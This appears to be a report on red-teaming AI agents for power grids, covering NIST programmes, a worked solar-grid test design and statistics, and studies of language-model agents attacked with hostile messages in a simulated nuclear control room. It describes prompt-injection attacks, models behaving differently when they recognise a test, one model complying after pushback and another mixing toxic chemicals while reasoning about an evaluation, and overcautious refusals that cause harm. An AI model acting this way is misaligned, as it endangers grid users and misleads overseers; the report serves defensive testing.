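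**Graceful degradation** means a system loses ability gradually as conditions worsen, instead of failing all at once. Sheh and Stanley's example is an optimization system that makes its decline visible and alerts human supervisors. Testers could remove sensor readings one by one from a demand forecaster. A good forecaster would report growing uncertainty instead of giving precise figures until they were badly wrong.

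**Fail-safe operation** means that a system moves to a safe condition when it fails. For a gas burner, that usually means closing the valve. On a power grid the safe condition is harder to specify, because disconnecting an overloaded line protects the line but pushes its current onto others. If an operator agent stops working, the control room could keep its last instructions, cancel them or go back to a schedule made the day before. The utility has to decide which of these it should do before anyone can test whether the agent fails safely.

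Adversarial robustness means that a system keeps working properly when someone tries to make it fail. The note emphasizes robustness at every stage of a system's life, which would include training and later updates as well as daily use. In one example, a plant monitoring system is hardened against adversarial input, and its owner also watches for conditions outside "verified regions of validity", the range in which testing has shown that the system works. An attacker who can push the model outside that range may not need to break it.

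Rigorous test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) would link these properties, and Sheh and Stanley apply it to whole systems that include AI. That scope is right for an operator agent because its tools need testing as well as its model. The note does not mention red-teaming by name, but adversarial robustness would be hard to show without it.

NIST also wants the profile to help operators tell developers and suppliers what they need, which could matter just as much in practice. A small utility has little bargaining power with a large AI company, but if hundreds of utilities required the same test in their contracts, suppliers would have a reason to run it. The note also mentions AI bills of materials, which list a system's components and would help a buyer trace a flaw that came from further up the supply chain.

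NIST's *Concept Note* invites operators, suppliers and researchers to join a "community of interest" and comment on drafts. As of early December 2026, NIST does not appear to have published a draft of the profile. NIST is also updating its main security guide for operational technology, the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), and issued a draft on September 21. The draft's list of changes covers asset management, network monitoring and several new sectors, but does not mention AI.

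### How NIST measures AI systems

NIST has recently put more effort into measurement in general than into red-teaming. Its draft AI 200-2 describes TEVV-Athlon, a four-stage method for designing an assessment. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) explains that an organization starts from its own objectives, then chooses "events" and "tools" that produce data on what it wants to measure. A utility might combine a simulated storm, a red-team exercise and a trial with control room staff. It could also leave out the red team, since it chooses the events itself. Comments on the draft closed on October 6.

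NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces AI 800-2, a draft voluntary guide to benchmarking language models and agents. AI 800-3 covers the uncertainty in benchmark scores. NIST applied a statistical technique called a generalized linear mixed model to results from 22 leading language models on three benchmarks, and found that in many cases the technique measured uncertainty more precisely than current methods.

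That kind of precision helps a utility compare two products whose scores are a few points apart. It is less useful for predicting the result of an attack, because statistics of this sort usually treat the test questions as a sample from a wider pool, whereas an attacker looks for the one question in the pool that the model gets wrong.

NIST also runs some tests itself. The AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which it launched in July 2026, takes models that developers volunteer and tests them on data the models have never seen. In the programme's road map, NIST (2026) explains that hiding the data prevents models from training on the answers. Outside organizations can supply a dataset and a task, and NIST measures how well leading models perform the task. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, the first three tasks involve controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices), sorting human genetic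 variants, and recognizing public safety events in images.

None of these tasks involves energy, but a utility or equipment maker could propose one, such as diagnosing faults from records it would never publish. NIST plans to add enough security to handle sensitive but unclassified government data. AITE started with results from a single model, though, and the timing of its four growth phases depends on capacity and interest. AITE also isn't red-teaming, because nobody changes the data in response to what the model does.

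### The centre that tests models before release

The NIST work closest to testing before public release takes place at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The centre was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until it took its current name.

On May 5, 2026, the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 evaluations so far, including some on models that were still unreleased. The agreements allow testing before and after release, in classified settings if necessary, and experts from other agencies may take part.

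Developers often give the centre versions of a model with safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators can then measure what the model could do for an attacker who got past its refusals, which is a sensible way to estimate the worst case. To measure how hard the safeguards are to get past, testers need the version that customers will use. A complete misuse test of a model that might help someone attack a utility would include both versions.

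The centre concentrates on cyber, biological and chemical risks, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The cyber work is directly relevant to energy, but the centre tests general models and doesn't usually test a utility's agent with its own tools and procedures. The centre coordinates with the Energy Department, which could eventually let it use the department's testbeds.

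The centre publishes some of its results in its news list, including evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and joint tests with its British counterpart. It is also taking comments until February 22, 2027 on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", roughly how much more a person can do with a model than without it. A utility may still find no results for a particular American model, because the May announcement contains no commitment to publish them.

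A separate NIST project uses AI to defend critical infrastructure, including power grids, rather than testing AI systems. In August 2026 NIST and the Energy Department agreed to work together on the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up science with AI. Under that programme, the AI Economic Security Center to Secure U.S. Critical Infrastructure from Cyberthreats, which NIST runs with the nonprofit MITRE, will develop AI agents that detect cyberattacks and repair the damage at very high speed. CyberScoop reported a combined budget of $20 million for this centre and one on manufacturing.

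The infrastructure centre builds AI agents, and NIST's announcement does not mention testing them before release. These agents need red-teaming badly, because an attacker could trick an agent that isolates compromised computers within seconds into isolating a healthy one that a control room depends on. The first example in the infrastructure concept note is an agent of this kind with tested guardrails, so NIST's project would be a good place to try out the profile. However, the project lasts two years and could finish before NIST completes the guidance.

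### Measured against the 2023 promise

The White House promised "rigorous standards" in 2023. For red-team testing, a rigorous standard would need to set at least four things: an attack budget, a pass mark, who must do the testing, and who gets to see the results. The attack budget is the time, access and number of attempts that testers get. Without one, "no failures found" could mean that testers spent a month looking or only an afternoon. The pass mark is the result that counts as good enough.

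| NIST work | Attack budget | Pass mark | Tester | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk framework 1.0 and AI 600-1 | None set | Organization sets its own risk tolerance | Organization chooses; may use its own staff | No duty |
| AI 800-1, second draft | No fixed amount | Developer decides what risk is acceptable | Developer, with or without outsiders | Recommends some disclosure |
| TEVV-Athlon draft | Organization designs the test | Organization sets the objectives | Organization chooses | No duty |
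| CAISSI agreements | Not disclosed | None announced | Government evaluators | No general duty announced |
| AITE | Fixed hidden data, no attacker | None; NIST reports scores | NIST | Public leaderboard naming each model |

NIST has therefore produced many parts of the standard that the White House described, but not the standard itself. These parts include a vocabulary for attacks, software to run them and methods for reporting uncertainty. CAISSI supplies testers from outside the developer, and AITE makes publication automatic for participants. Neither programme tests an operator agent by attacking it on a simulated grid.

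As far as outsiders can tell, the White House's unpublished framework does not fill the gap. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration declined to give Protect Democracy key documents, despite a September agreement that followed the group's lawsuit.

### Flexible guidance or fixed requirements

Industry groups mostly defend NIST's approach. TechNet (2025), a network of technology executives, praised the agency for helping companies design suitable tests "rather than mandating prescriptive TEVV methods". It was commenting on NIST's outline for a general testing standard, which NIST hopes international standards bodies will build on. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants testing frameworks to stay "agile" as the technology changes. This position has some merit, because a forecasting model and an agent that drafts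 switching orders can fail in such different ways that one test would suit neither.

The more serious argument is that nobody yet knows how to measure some of these risks well. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) asked NIST to label practices in the first draft of AI 800-1 as "aspirational" where no technical guidance existed. Abbate and Lekas, writing for the association, objected that NIST had acknowledged gaps in measurement science without adjusting its recommendations enough, so companies would have to follow advice that might not be feasible. A bad fixed test could also be worse than none if a utility trusted an agent because it had passed.

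NIST wrote in a post on measurement that many AI evaluations don't specify precisely what they measured, let alone whether the measurement is valid. Developers don't need any scientific advance to state what they measured, but many evidently don't do so voluntarily, which is an argument for requiring it.

Those who want firmer rules argue that a company that chooses its own test, testers and pass mark has an incentive to choose ones that won't delay a release. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) asked NIST to add risk thresholds to AI 800-1. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the country should not accept high-stakes AI outputs purely on "institutional faith".

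The two camps agree more than their slogans suggest. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, a group supported by large AI developers, asked for separate and detailed guidance on testing advanced general-purpose systems. Such guidance would not have to be compulsory, but a regulator could adopt it.

Voluntary guidance can also become a standard that companies are held to, even if no one decides that it should. Crowell & Moring (2026), a law firm, expects that another voluntary NIST document, a draft profile on AI and cybersecurity, could become a de facto benchmark for regulators and for people suing companies. The same could happen with the infrastructure profile. If a court or a state law treats a vague document as the measure of reasonable care, a utility can meet it with paperwork. NIST has published a report on possible ways to judge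 whether AI standards achieve their goals, such as reducing harm, but few people have tried to do so.

Energy companies have an advantage in this dispute because their engineers already know what counts as a failure. Voltage limits, line ratings and the N-1 check (whether the grid can withstand the loss of any one component) apply regardless of which software gave the advice. A regulator could fail an AI system for any instruction that would violate these requirements, without waiting for a general science of AI measurement.

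The attack budget is much harder to specify. A rule that lists particular attacks has the same weakness as any fixed set, and if the rule sets a number of hours for a skilled team, the result depends on the team. The most workable rule would probably fix the physical limits and let testers choose their attacks, but require them to report their time, access, employer and every failure. Full results could go to the regulator and the utilities that use the system, with a public summary that leaves out anything useful to an attacker. NIST could write that template now, but only NERC and FERC, or legislators, could make power companies use it.

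## How a worst-case test is designed, and what a finite test can prove

A utility can write a red-team test with fixed physical limits without waiting for a regulator. The fictional example below uses a much simpler grid than any real one but involves the same decisions.

An operator agent advises a small town's utility on how much solar power the local grid can accept. Solar farms beside the town can produce up to 6 megawatts (MW). The town uses between 1 MW on a mild Sunday morning and 4 MW on a hot afternoon. Two parallel lines connect it to the main grid. When the farms produce more than the town uses, the surplus flows out to the main grid and raises the town's voltage. When they produce less, power flows in and the voltage drops. The voltage has to stay between 0.95 and 1.05 times its nominal (intended) value.

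Voltage in this grid follows a simple formula:

V = 1.01 + k × (S − D)

S is solar output and D is the town's demand, both in MW. The factor k is 0.01 when both lines work. If one line fails, the other carries all the power and k doubles to 0.02. With 6 MW of solar, 3 MW of demand and both lines working, the voltage is 1.04, which is within limits.

### Hazards, unsafe states and the threat model

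The utility first lists what could go wrong physically. FERC's *Reliability Primer* (2024) explains that low voltage can damage motors, while high voltage can overcome insulation and cause dangerous electric arcs. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for evaluating AI systems, recommends recording each harm's severity, reach, duration and reversibility, and rating it as if no safeguards existed. Nobody has validated the method yet, but this part makes sense, since an engineer who marks a hazard as minor because a safeguard exists may never test the safeguard.

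An agent that refuses solar whenever it is unsure is not safe in this town. Suppose a line fails on a hot afternoon and the agent, trying to be careful, recommends accepting no solar. Demand is 4 MW, so the voltage falls to 1.01 − 0.02 × 4 = 0.93. The town needs at least 1 MW of solar to keep the voltage within limits.

Next, the utility defines the unsafe state. A trial counts as a failure if carrying out the agent's recommendation would hold the voltage outside 0.95 to 1.05 for more than a minute. A simulator can score that, so nobody has to judge whether the advice was reasonable. Similarly, NERC's *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements* already requires grid planners to set their own limits for steady voltage and, for brief disturbances, a minimum voltage and a maximum time below it.

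In the utility's threat model, the attacker is an outsider who wants to push the voltage outside its limits. The attacker can falsify one demand reading at a time, place text in a document the agent reads, and see the agent's recommendations but not the model's internal workings.

Zografopoulos and colleagues also list attacks on customers' demand, on communications and timing, and on the inverters that connect solar panels to the grid. The utility leaves these out to keep the test manageable, so a pass won't show that the agent can cope with them. The utility should record the omission beside the result, because people who see only the word "passed" will assume the test covered more than it did.

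### How engineers choose severe cases

Engineers have long had to choose which cases to study, because a grid has far more possible states than anyone can simulate. N-1 analysis, which removes one component at a time, gives them a manageable list. It also lowers the amount of solar the agent should accept in this town. With demand at 3 MW, the agent could accept all 6 MW of solar and keep the voltage at 1.04, but the voltage would jump to 1.07 if a line failed. To withstand the loss of a line, the town can export no more than 2 MW, so the agent should recommend accepting at most 5 MW of solar.

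The utility also counts a recommendation as a failure if, when both lines are in service, losing either one would push the voltage out of limits. FERC notes that federal reliability law excludes local distribution, so a utility like this one might be applying this N-1 rule by choice.

NERC requires planners of the high-voltage grid to consider seven categories of contingency, from the loss of a single generator to a fault combined with a breaker that sticks. They simulate the cases they expect to be most severe and record in writing why they chose them. If the grid fails any of these tests, they need a plan to correct the problem. Planners also study extreme events, including hurricanes, wildfires and a successful cyberattack. They have to evaluate possible remedies for these events only if the simulation shows a cascading failure.

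PSERC, a university research centre for power systems, notes that the standard generally requires better performance for more likely contingencies, although each result is either a pass or a fail. A red team could adopt both the written rationale and the stricter standard for more likely attacks.

Hazard analysis begins with what a system does. In one common form, a team asks, for each signal, what would happen if it were missing, too high, too low or late. For this agent, the demand reading is the obvious signal to start with.

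Both methods rely on engineers being able to list the ways a part can fail. A power line, for example, is either in service or out of service. But an operator agent can fail because of a sentence in a document, even while every power line and sensor is working, and nobody can list every such sentence. Ordinary software can be unpredictable too, as Spring and Bawa argue, but engineers can usually trace its failures to particular lines of code and look for the same mistake elsewhere. A trained model's behavior isn't written in lines of code that engineers could inspect in this way.

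N-1 analysis also treats the loss of one component as the basic case, but if ten towns use the same model, one hostile message could mislead all ten agents within an hour.

Robot experiments have shown that a model can recognize a danger and still go ahead, another failure that a conventional hazard analysis could easily leave out. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) gave six leading models 11 laboratory and household tasks, each with a harmless-sounding instruction and a danger somewhere in the scene. In one, the model has to put down a knife when the only free space is a child's toy box. In 73% of the runs that ended in an unsafe action, the model had pointed out the danger before going ahead. In most of the unsafe runs, a warning would therefore have repeated what the model had already written, although an engineer would normally add one on the assumption that the model hadn't noticed the danger.

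The utility ends up with four basic scenarios, which the testers can vary and combine:

| Scenario | What happens | Unsafe recommendation | Resulting voltage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm | A line fails on a hot afternoon with demand at 4 MW | Accept no solar | 0.93 |
| Lost sensor | The demand reading sticks at 4 MW while real demand falls to 1 MW | Accept 6 MW | 1.06 |
| False data | An attacker makes 3 MW of demand look like 4 MW | Accept 6 MW | 1.04, or 1.07 if a line fails |
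| Hostile message | A false document says both lines work when one is out; demand is 3 MW | Accept 6 MW | 1.07 |

### Attack budget, pass mark and retest

The utility gives two testers, a power engineer and a specialist in attacking language models, ten working days with a simulator. They search for failures by trying an attack, seeing how the agent responds and changing their approach. Then they run 150 scored trials, each of which includes an attack. A program draws the trials at random from a wide range of demand levels, weather, sensor faults and attacks.

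The search shows whether skilled people can find a failure within the budget. Its success rate means little, because the testers concentrate on whatever looks weakest. The scored random trials give a meaningful rate, but only for attacks drawn in the same way. Anyone who publishes an attack success rate should therefore make clear whether it came from the search or the random trials.

Before the first scored trial, the utility writes down the pass mark, which is no failures in 150. If it waited for the results, it could set the mark to allow however many failures had occurred. It also limits excess caution. Of 100 ordinary situations with no attack, there may be at most five in which the agent turns away solar power that the grid could safely accept. In Alt's experiment, two GPT models rarely acted unsafely but left 19% to 28% of the harmless versions of the tasks unfinished, though problems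 with the simulator explain some of the unfinished tasks.

Suppose the agent fails on trial 41, when a false document leads it to treat both lines as working. The developer changes the agent so that it reads the lines' status only from sensors on the switches. The testers repeat the failed trial, try variations on it, and then run 150 new trials. They can't just run the remaining 109, because the first 41 tested the agent before it was changed.

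Srivastava proposes recording which components each piece of evidence depends on, so that a change invalidates only the evidence it affects. That could work for a new sensor connection. But retraining the model could alter the agent's response to anything, so the safe course then is to repeat the whole test.

Repeated testing can also let a bad agent pass by luck. An agent that fails 2% of attacks has about a 5% chance of passing 150 trials in a row. If the developer's repairs don't help and the testers run ten full rounds, the chance that at least one round is clean rises to about 39%. The utility should limit the number of rounds or require more trials in each new one. It should also report the failed rounds along with the clean one.

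### What 150 clean trials prove

Suppose the agent passes in the first round. Zero failures in 150 trials does not mean that its failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, a single trial is clean with probability 1 − p, and n independent trials are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. Statisticians then ask how high p could be before a clean run became a surprise, usually taking "surprise" to mean a chance of less than 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

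p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 150 clean trials, it is 1.98%, or about 2%.

The 3/n rule is familiar in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended using it for samples of more than 30 cases and urged surgeons to remember it when they read reports of operations with no complications. An energy company has the same reason to be careful when its AI system has been through only a few tests without a failure.

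The 95% is a property of the test and isn't the probability that this agent is safe. If an agent's true failure rate is above 2%, it will pass a test of this size less than 5% of the time. The bound also depends on the pass mark. If the utility had allowed one failure in 150, the bound after one failure would have been about 3.1%.

A percentage is hard to judge without knowing how often attackers will try. Suppose they make 200 attempts a year:

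| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Expected failures a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 10% | 20 |
| 150 | 2% | 4 |
| 299 | 1% | 2 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.2 |

The 150 trials are compatible with four successful attacks a year. A utility that wants to expect no more than one successful attack in five years needs a bound of 0.1%, which requires about 3,000 clean trials. Even at that rate, the chance of at least one successful attack in a given year is 18%. If each trial takes ten minutes, one simulator can finish 3,000 in about three weeks of continuous running. A test with physical equipment and staff present would take far longer.

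Before choosing the number of trials, the utility should decide how many failures a year it could tolerate and estimate the number of attacks. The estimate of attacks is the weak point, because few utilities can know how often someone will try to mislead a system they have just installed.

A failure in the test also wouldn't always cause an outage, since an operator might reject the bad advice. Srivastava writes the expected loss per attempt as the product of the probability of a failure, the probability that a failure leads to harm, and the average severity of that harm. If the agent fails in 2% of 200 attempts a year, operators miss one bad recommendation in ten, and each miss causes a three-hour outage, the expected outage time is 200 × 0.02 × 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 hours a year.

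The "one in ten" is a guess until someone tests the operators. If the utility instead multiplies the 95% upper bounds for each probability, the result is more pessimistic than a 95% upper bound on the combined probability. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns about this effect.

### When the bound fails

The formula assumes independent trials. Suppose the testers had written only 15 scenarios and run each of them ten times. If the agent gave the same answer each time a scenario was repeated, they would have 15 independent results instead of 150, and the upper bound would be 18% instead of 2%. Repeated runs are usually only partly alike, so the real upper bound would lie somewhere between the two. The testers could not tell where from a test without failures, because every result would be identical.

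Alt dealt with this problem by counting tasks, not runs, when calculating uncertainty. Each model attempted each task ten times in every setting, and the failures clustered heavily in certain tasks. When models saw a photograph of a candle near a curtain, they gave the unsafe answer in 57 of 60 runs. They failed a task about clearing away laboratory leftovers in only 15 of 360 runs across all settings. A tester who had chosen only the second task could have collected hundreds of runs and learned almost nothing about the first.

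For the same reason, NIST's *New Report* gives a wider margin of error to a score that estimates performance on all similar questions than to one that describes performance only on the fixed set.

The bound also doesn't hold when real conditions differ from those in the test. Suppose the agent fails in 0.5% of attacks in calm weather and 10% in storms, and that 5% of the trials include a storm. Its average failure rate in the test is just under 1%, so it has a fair chance of passing. During a week of storms its failure rate is 10%, and an attacker could use weather forecasts to wait for such a week.

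Changing how a model connects to the world can matter even more. Alt gave models the same information about each danger in six settings, from a chat about an imagined robot to step-by-step control of a simulated robot arm. The share of unsafe runs rose from 14% in chat to 47% in simulated control. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, it rose from 2% to 80%. The three closed-weight models in the experiment, whose developers keep the weights private, showed no measurable increase. But a utility can't tell from a chat test whether its own model will become less safe when it controls equipment.

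These percentages come from robot tasks, so they can't be assumed to hold in a control room. But there is broader evidence of the same problem. Researchers at Princeton University examined 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs. They told NIST that their preliminary findings were consistent with field reports of a gap between benchmark scores and results in real use.

Adaptive attackers are the most difficult problem because they learn from each attempt. Even an attacker who learns nothing benefits from persistence. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, 35 attempts give a slightly better than even chance of at least one success. An attacker who does learn can do much better. Once an attack works, it may work almost every time until somebody notices, so the 2% average no longer describes the risk.

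A little persistence changed one model's results in Alt's experiment. When it controlled a robot, Claude Fable 5.2 carried out the dangerous instruction at once in 2 of 220 runs. In 54 more, it first declined but then complied after a scripted operator pushed back up to three times. The two GPT models never complied after pushback in 1,131 runs. The 3/n rule would put an upper bound of about 0.3% on their rate of doing so, but the runs cover only 11 tasks, and the script, unlike a determined person, did not respond to the models' arguments.

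To measure the risk from adaptive attackers, testers would have to count whole attacking teams instead of single attempts. If 29 independent teams of similar skill each spent ten days on the agent and all of them failed, the utility could put a 95% upper bound of 10% on the share of such teams that would succeed. Almost nobody can afford that many teams. With one team, the utility can accurately report only that two people with the stated skills and access did not find a way in after ten days, which is a weaker claim than a percentage.

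### What formal verification can add

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system cannot enter an unsafe state, given stated assumptions. The proof covers every case that fits those assumptions, including attacks nobody thought of, so it does not rely on a sample of cases.

The town could put a small fixed program, a limiter, between the agent and the solar farms' settings. The limiter raises any recommendation below 1 MW to 1 MW and cuts any above 3 MW to 3 MW. Because voltage rises with solar and falls with demand, engineers only need to check the extremes. With 3 MW of solar and 1 MW of demand, the voltage is 1.03 on two lines and 1.05 on one. With 1 MW of solar and 4 MW of demand, it is 0.98 on two lines and 0.95 on one. These four calculations cover every combination in between, and no message to the agent can change them.

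Srivastava recommends a similar design for AI systems in general, in which a mechanism independent of the model's output enforces every limit on what the system can do.

The limiter wastes some solar power. On a day with 3 MW of demand, the grid could safely accept 5 MW, but the limiter blocks 2 MW of it. A limiter that read the demand sensor could allow more when demand is high, but an attacker who falsified the reading could then defeat both the limiter and the agent.

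The proof also holds only if its assumptions do. If the utility rearranges its network and k rises to 0.03, the "safe" maximum of 3 MW gives a voltage of 1.07 when demand is 1 MW. If thick cloud keeps the solar farms below 1 MW, the limiter cannot make up the difference. The proof also doesn't cover an intruder who replaces the limiter's code. Engineers still have to test whether the real grid matches the formula, and repeat the test when the grid changes.

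Proving something useful about the agent itself is much harder. Spring and Bawa cite Rice's theorem and write that one cannot prove non-trivial properties of computer programs "in general". The theorem rules out a single procedure that gives the right answer for every program, but it allows proofs about particular programs. For example, researchers have proved limits on the outputs of small neural networks for every input in a defined range.

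Before engineers could prove mathematically that a language-model agent resists hostile messages, they would have to define exactly which messages are hostile and how the agent should respond to each, which is already difficult. For now, the sensible approach is to prove what the limiter does and red-team the agent behind it.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a valve, a language model may behave differently when it is being tested, because it can sometimes detect the test.

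In 2025, Needham and colleagues asked nine leading models to sort 1,000 transcripts into tests and real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agentic tasks, in which a model works through a series of steps with tools, as an operator agent does. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues revised the method and tested 12 models, which scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each closed-weight developer did best. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that the internal signs of this ability grow predictably with model size across 15 open-weight models.

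A model that can recognise a test when asked may not act on that recognition unasked, and the evidence on whether models do so is mixed. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk that covers a study of scheming in AI models, reports that covert behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's reasoning about being in a test. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that a reasoning model's statements about being in a test had little effect on its behaviour.

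Alt's results fall in between. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the runs in which it seemed to suspect a test and 39% of the others. The other two open-weight models also acted unsafely less often when they seemed to suspect a test, but Alt found that suspicion had no systematic influence on outcomes. Suspicion can also make behaviour worse. In one run, a model noted that the right answer might be to refuse, reasoned that "the eval probably wants the pour done", and mixed two chemicals that produce a toxic gas.

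The utility's 150 clean trials may show only how the agent behaves when it suspects a test. Suppose it recognises half of the trials and always behaves well in those. Only the other 75 are then evidence of how it behaves in real use, and the upper bound on its failure rate there doubles to about 4%. If it recognises nine in ten, only 15 trials count and the bound is 18%. If it recognises all of them, the test puts no limit on the failure rate in real use.

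Reading an agent's output is not a reliable way to find out whether it has detected a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined six open-weight models and found that all of them distinguished tests from real conversations in their internal activity, but at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it had done so. Measuring internal activity requires access to the model's weights, which a utility that rents a closed model does not have. Heidari and colleagues also report that an outside evaluator declined to issue a judgement on a leading model because the model mentioned being in a test too often for the results to be reliable.

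Testers can make a model less likely to recognize a test. In early versions of Alt's experiment, models that met a danger straight away often suspected a test, so Alt put one or two routine tasks before it. The utility could do the same by starting each trial with an hour of ordinary recorded readings and requests. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that the plausibility of the task affected recognition more than the realism of the scenario. If this holds for grids, whether staff would ever make the request matters more than whether the simulator looks like a real control room.

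The utility can also measure how well the agent can still tell simulations from real use. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute, test for this ability in the same evaluation in which they look for sabotage. A supplier could show its agent a mix of recorded and simulated control room shifts and report how well it told them apart. A score near 0.5 would make the 150 clean trials more believable, provided the agent answered honestly.

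The limiter keeps the setting between 1 and 3 MW whether or not the agent has detected that it is in a test, so it does not have this weakness.

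## What experiments in simulated control rooms and grids found

Researchers in South Korea ran a test much like the fictional town's, with a nuclear plant in place of the solar farms. In *NRT-Bench*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) put language models in charge of a simulated reactor and sent them hostile messages. Under identical attacks, four models lost control of the plant's safety in 8.7% to 12.1% of sessions. The researchers work at the company AIM Intelligence and the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, neither of which developed the models.

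Other published experiments have attacked smaller AI systems that forecast demand and prices, detect intrusions or control grid equipment. Their results are hard to compare, mainly because the researchers gave their attackers very different powers.

### A nuclear control room run by language models

Five agents, all using the same language model, operate the simulated plant. A senior reactor operator has final command, two others look after the reactor and the turbine, a field operator carries out low-impact tasks, and a safety adviser reviews the team's decisions. A fixed program sorts each proposed action by its impact, and the higher-impact ones need approval from a simple rule-based stand-in for a human supervisor.

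Hostile messages can come from an outsider, someone posing as a member of staff, a compromised supplier, or a compromised AI assistant that the team consults. The attacker cannot touch the controls or change the plant's data. The attacks fall into four types: impersonating authority, creating urgency, escalating gradually and extracting hidden information.

Each session lasted up to ten turns. Another language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, served as an adaptive attacker. After each message, it received a short summary that included the plant's general condition and whether a safeguard had blocked the message, and it used these summaries to choose its next message.

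The simulator tracks six critical safety functions, such as controlling the nuclear reaction, cooling the core and containing radioactivity. It recalculates them at every step, and a session counts as a failure as soon as the plant loses any one of them. As in the fictional town's test, an attack counts only if it causes an unsafe physical state. Getting an agent to agree to a dangerous action does not count if the plant is unaffected.

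### Whether the four models can be ranked

Lee and colleagues compared the models by sending each one the same messages, in the same order, from 149 recorded attack sessions. They also ran a larger test of two of the models, with new attacks written for each.

| Model | Failures in 149 fixed sessions | 95% confidence interval | Sessions that defeated only this model | Failure rate under fresh attacks |
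|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 (8.7%) | 5.2% to 14.4% | 7 | 37.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 17 (11.4%) | 7.2% to 17.5% | 13 | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 17 (11.4%) | 7.2% to 17.5% | 8 | Not tested |
| Gemma 4 26B | 18 (12.1%) | 7.8% to 18.3% | 9 | Not tested |

The 3/n rule covers only tests without failures, so these intervals need a different formula. For x failures in n sessions, the Wilson interval, a standard choice, is:

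(x + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(x(n − x)/n + 0.96)) / (n + 3.84)

The best model failed 13 times, which gives an interval of 5.2% to 14.4% for its failure rate, and the worst failed 18 times, which gives 7.8% to 18.3%. These intervals overlap too much for the test to rank the two models.

Because the models faced the same sessions, a more sensitive comparison counts only the sessions in which one model failed and the other did not. Claude Haiku 4.5 shared six of its 13 failures with any other model. Even if Gemma also failed in all six, Claude failed alone of the two in 7 sessions and Gemma in 12. Two equally robust models would produce a split at least that uneven about 36% of the time. A test would need roughly 1,300 sessions per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between failure rates of 8.7% and 12.1%.

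Fifty of the 149 sessions defeated at least one model, and none defeated all four. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models' vulnerabilities hardly overlap. The counts are also close to what chance would produce. If each model had failed at random, at its own rate and independently of the others, about 55 sessions would have defeated at least one model, and the chance of at least one session defeating all four would have been about 2%. Each model faced each session once, with one random seed, so a different seed might have produced a different list of failures. Repeated runs would show whether each model has its own weaknesses or whether much of the pattern is due to chance.

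Lee and colleagues suggest using several models as a panel in which any member can veto an action. In theory, a panel of all four models would have blocked all 50 successful attacks. The researchers call this an upper bound, and it is a generous one. It assumes that a model that kept the plant safe when in charge would also have vetoed another model's bad decision, which nobody tested. An attacker could also look for messages that work on the whole panel. The panel would sometimes block a good action too, which can be dangerous in an emergency.

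### Why fresh attacks reversed the order

The larger run tested GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 574 valid sessions each, across eight configurations. These varied whether the plant started in normal operation or with a small coolant leak, whether ten optional safeguards were all on or all off, and whether the safety adviser was present. GPT-5.4 mini failed in 23.7% of sessions and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 37.5%.

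The researchers' 95% intervals, 20.4% to 27.3% and 33.7% to 41.4%, do not overlap. Each configuration tried 36 groups of attack strategies twice each, so the sessions were not fully independent and the intervals are probably somewhat too narrow, but the gap of 14 percentage points is still large.

In the fixed replay, GPT-5.4 mini failed slightly more often than Claude, with 17 failures to 13. That difference could easily be chance, but chance doesn't easily explain why the 14-point gap disappeared. The most likely explanation is that the replayed attacks could not adapt. In the fresh run, the attacker read each team's reactions and adjusted, whereas the replay sent the next recorded message even if the team's last reply had made it pointless. Claude's failure rate in the replay was less than a quarter of its rate under fresh attacks, while GPT-5.4 mini's was about half.

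The recorded attacks may also have suited GPT's weaknesses better. Lee and colleagues generated some of them against a "seed defender", a model they used while building the collection, and write that this could bias the attacks towards that model's weaknesses. They don't name it, but a detail in their appendix points to GPT-5.4 mini. The 149 sessions include none from normal operation with every safeguard and the adviser switched on, because the attacks recorded in that configuration had all scored as clear failures. In the fresh run, GPT lost the plant in only 1 of 72 such sessions, while Claude lost it in 31. If GPT was the seed defender, the replay tested both models on attacks written for GPT.

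The missing configuration doesn't explain the reversal by itself. Without that problem, GPT would still have failed in about 27% of the fresh sessions and Claude in about 37%.

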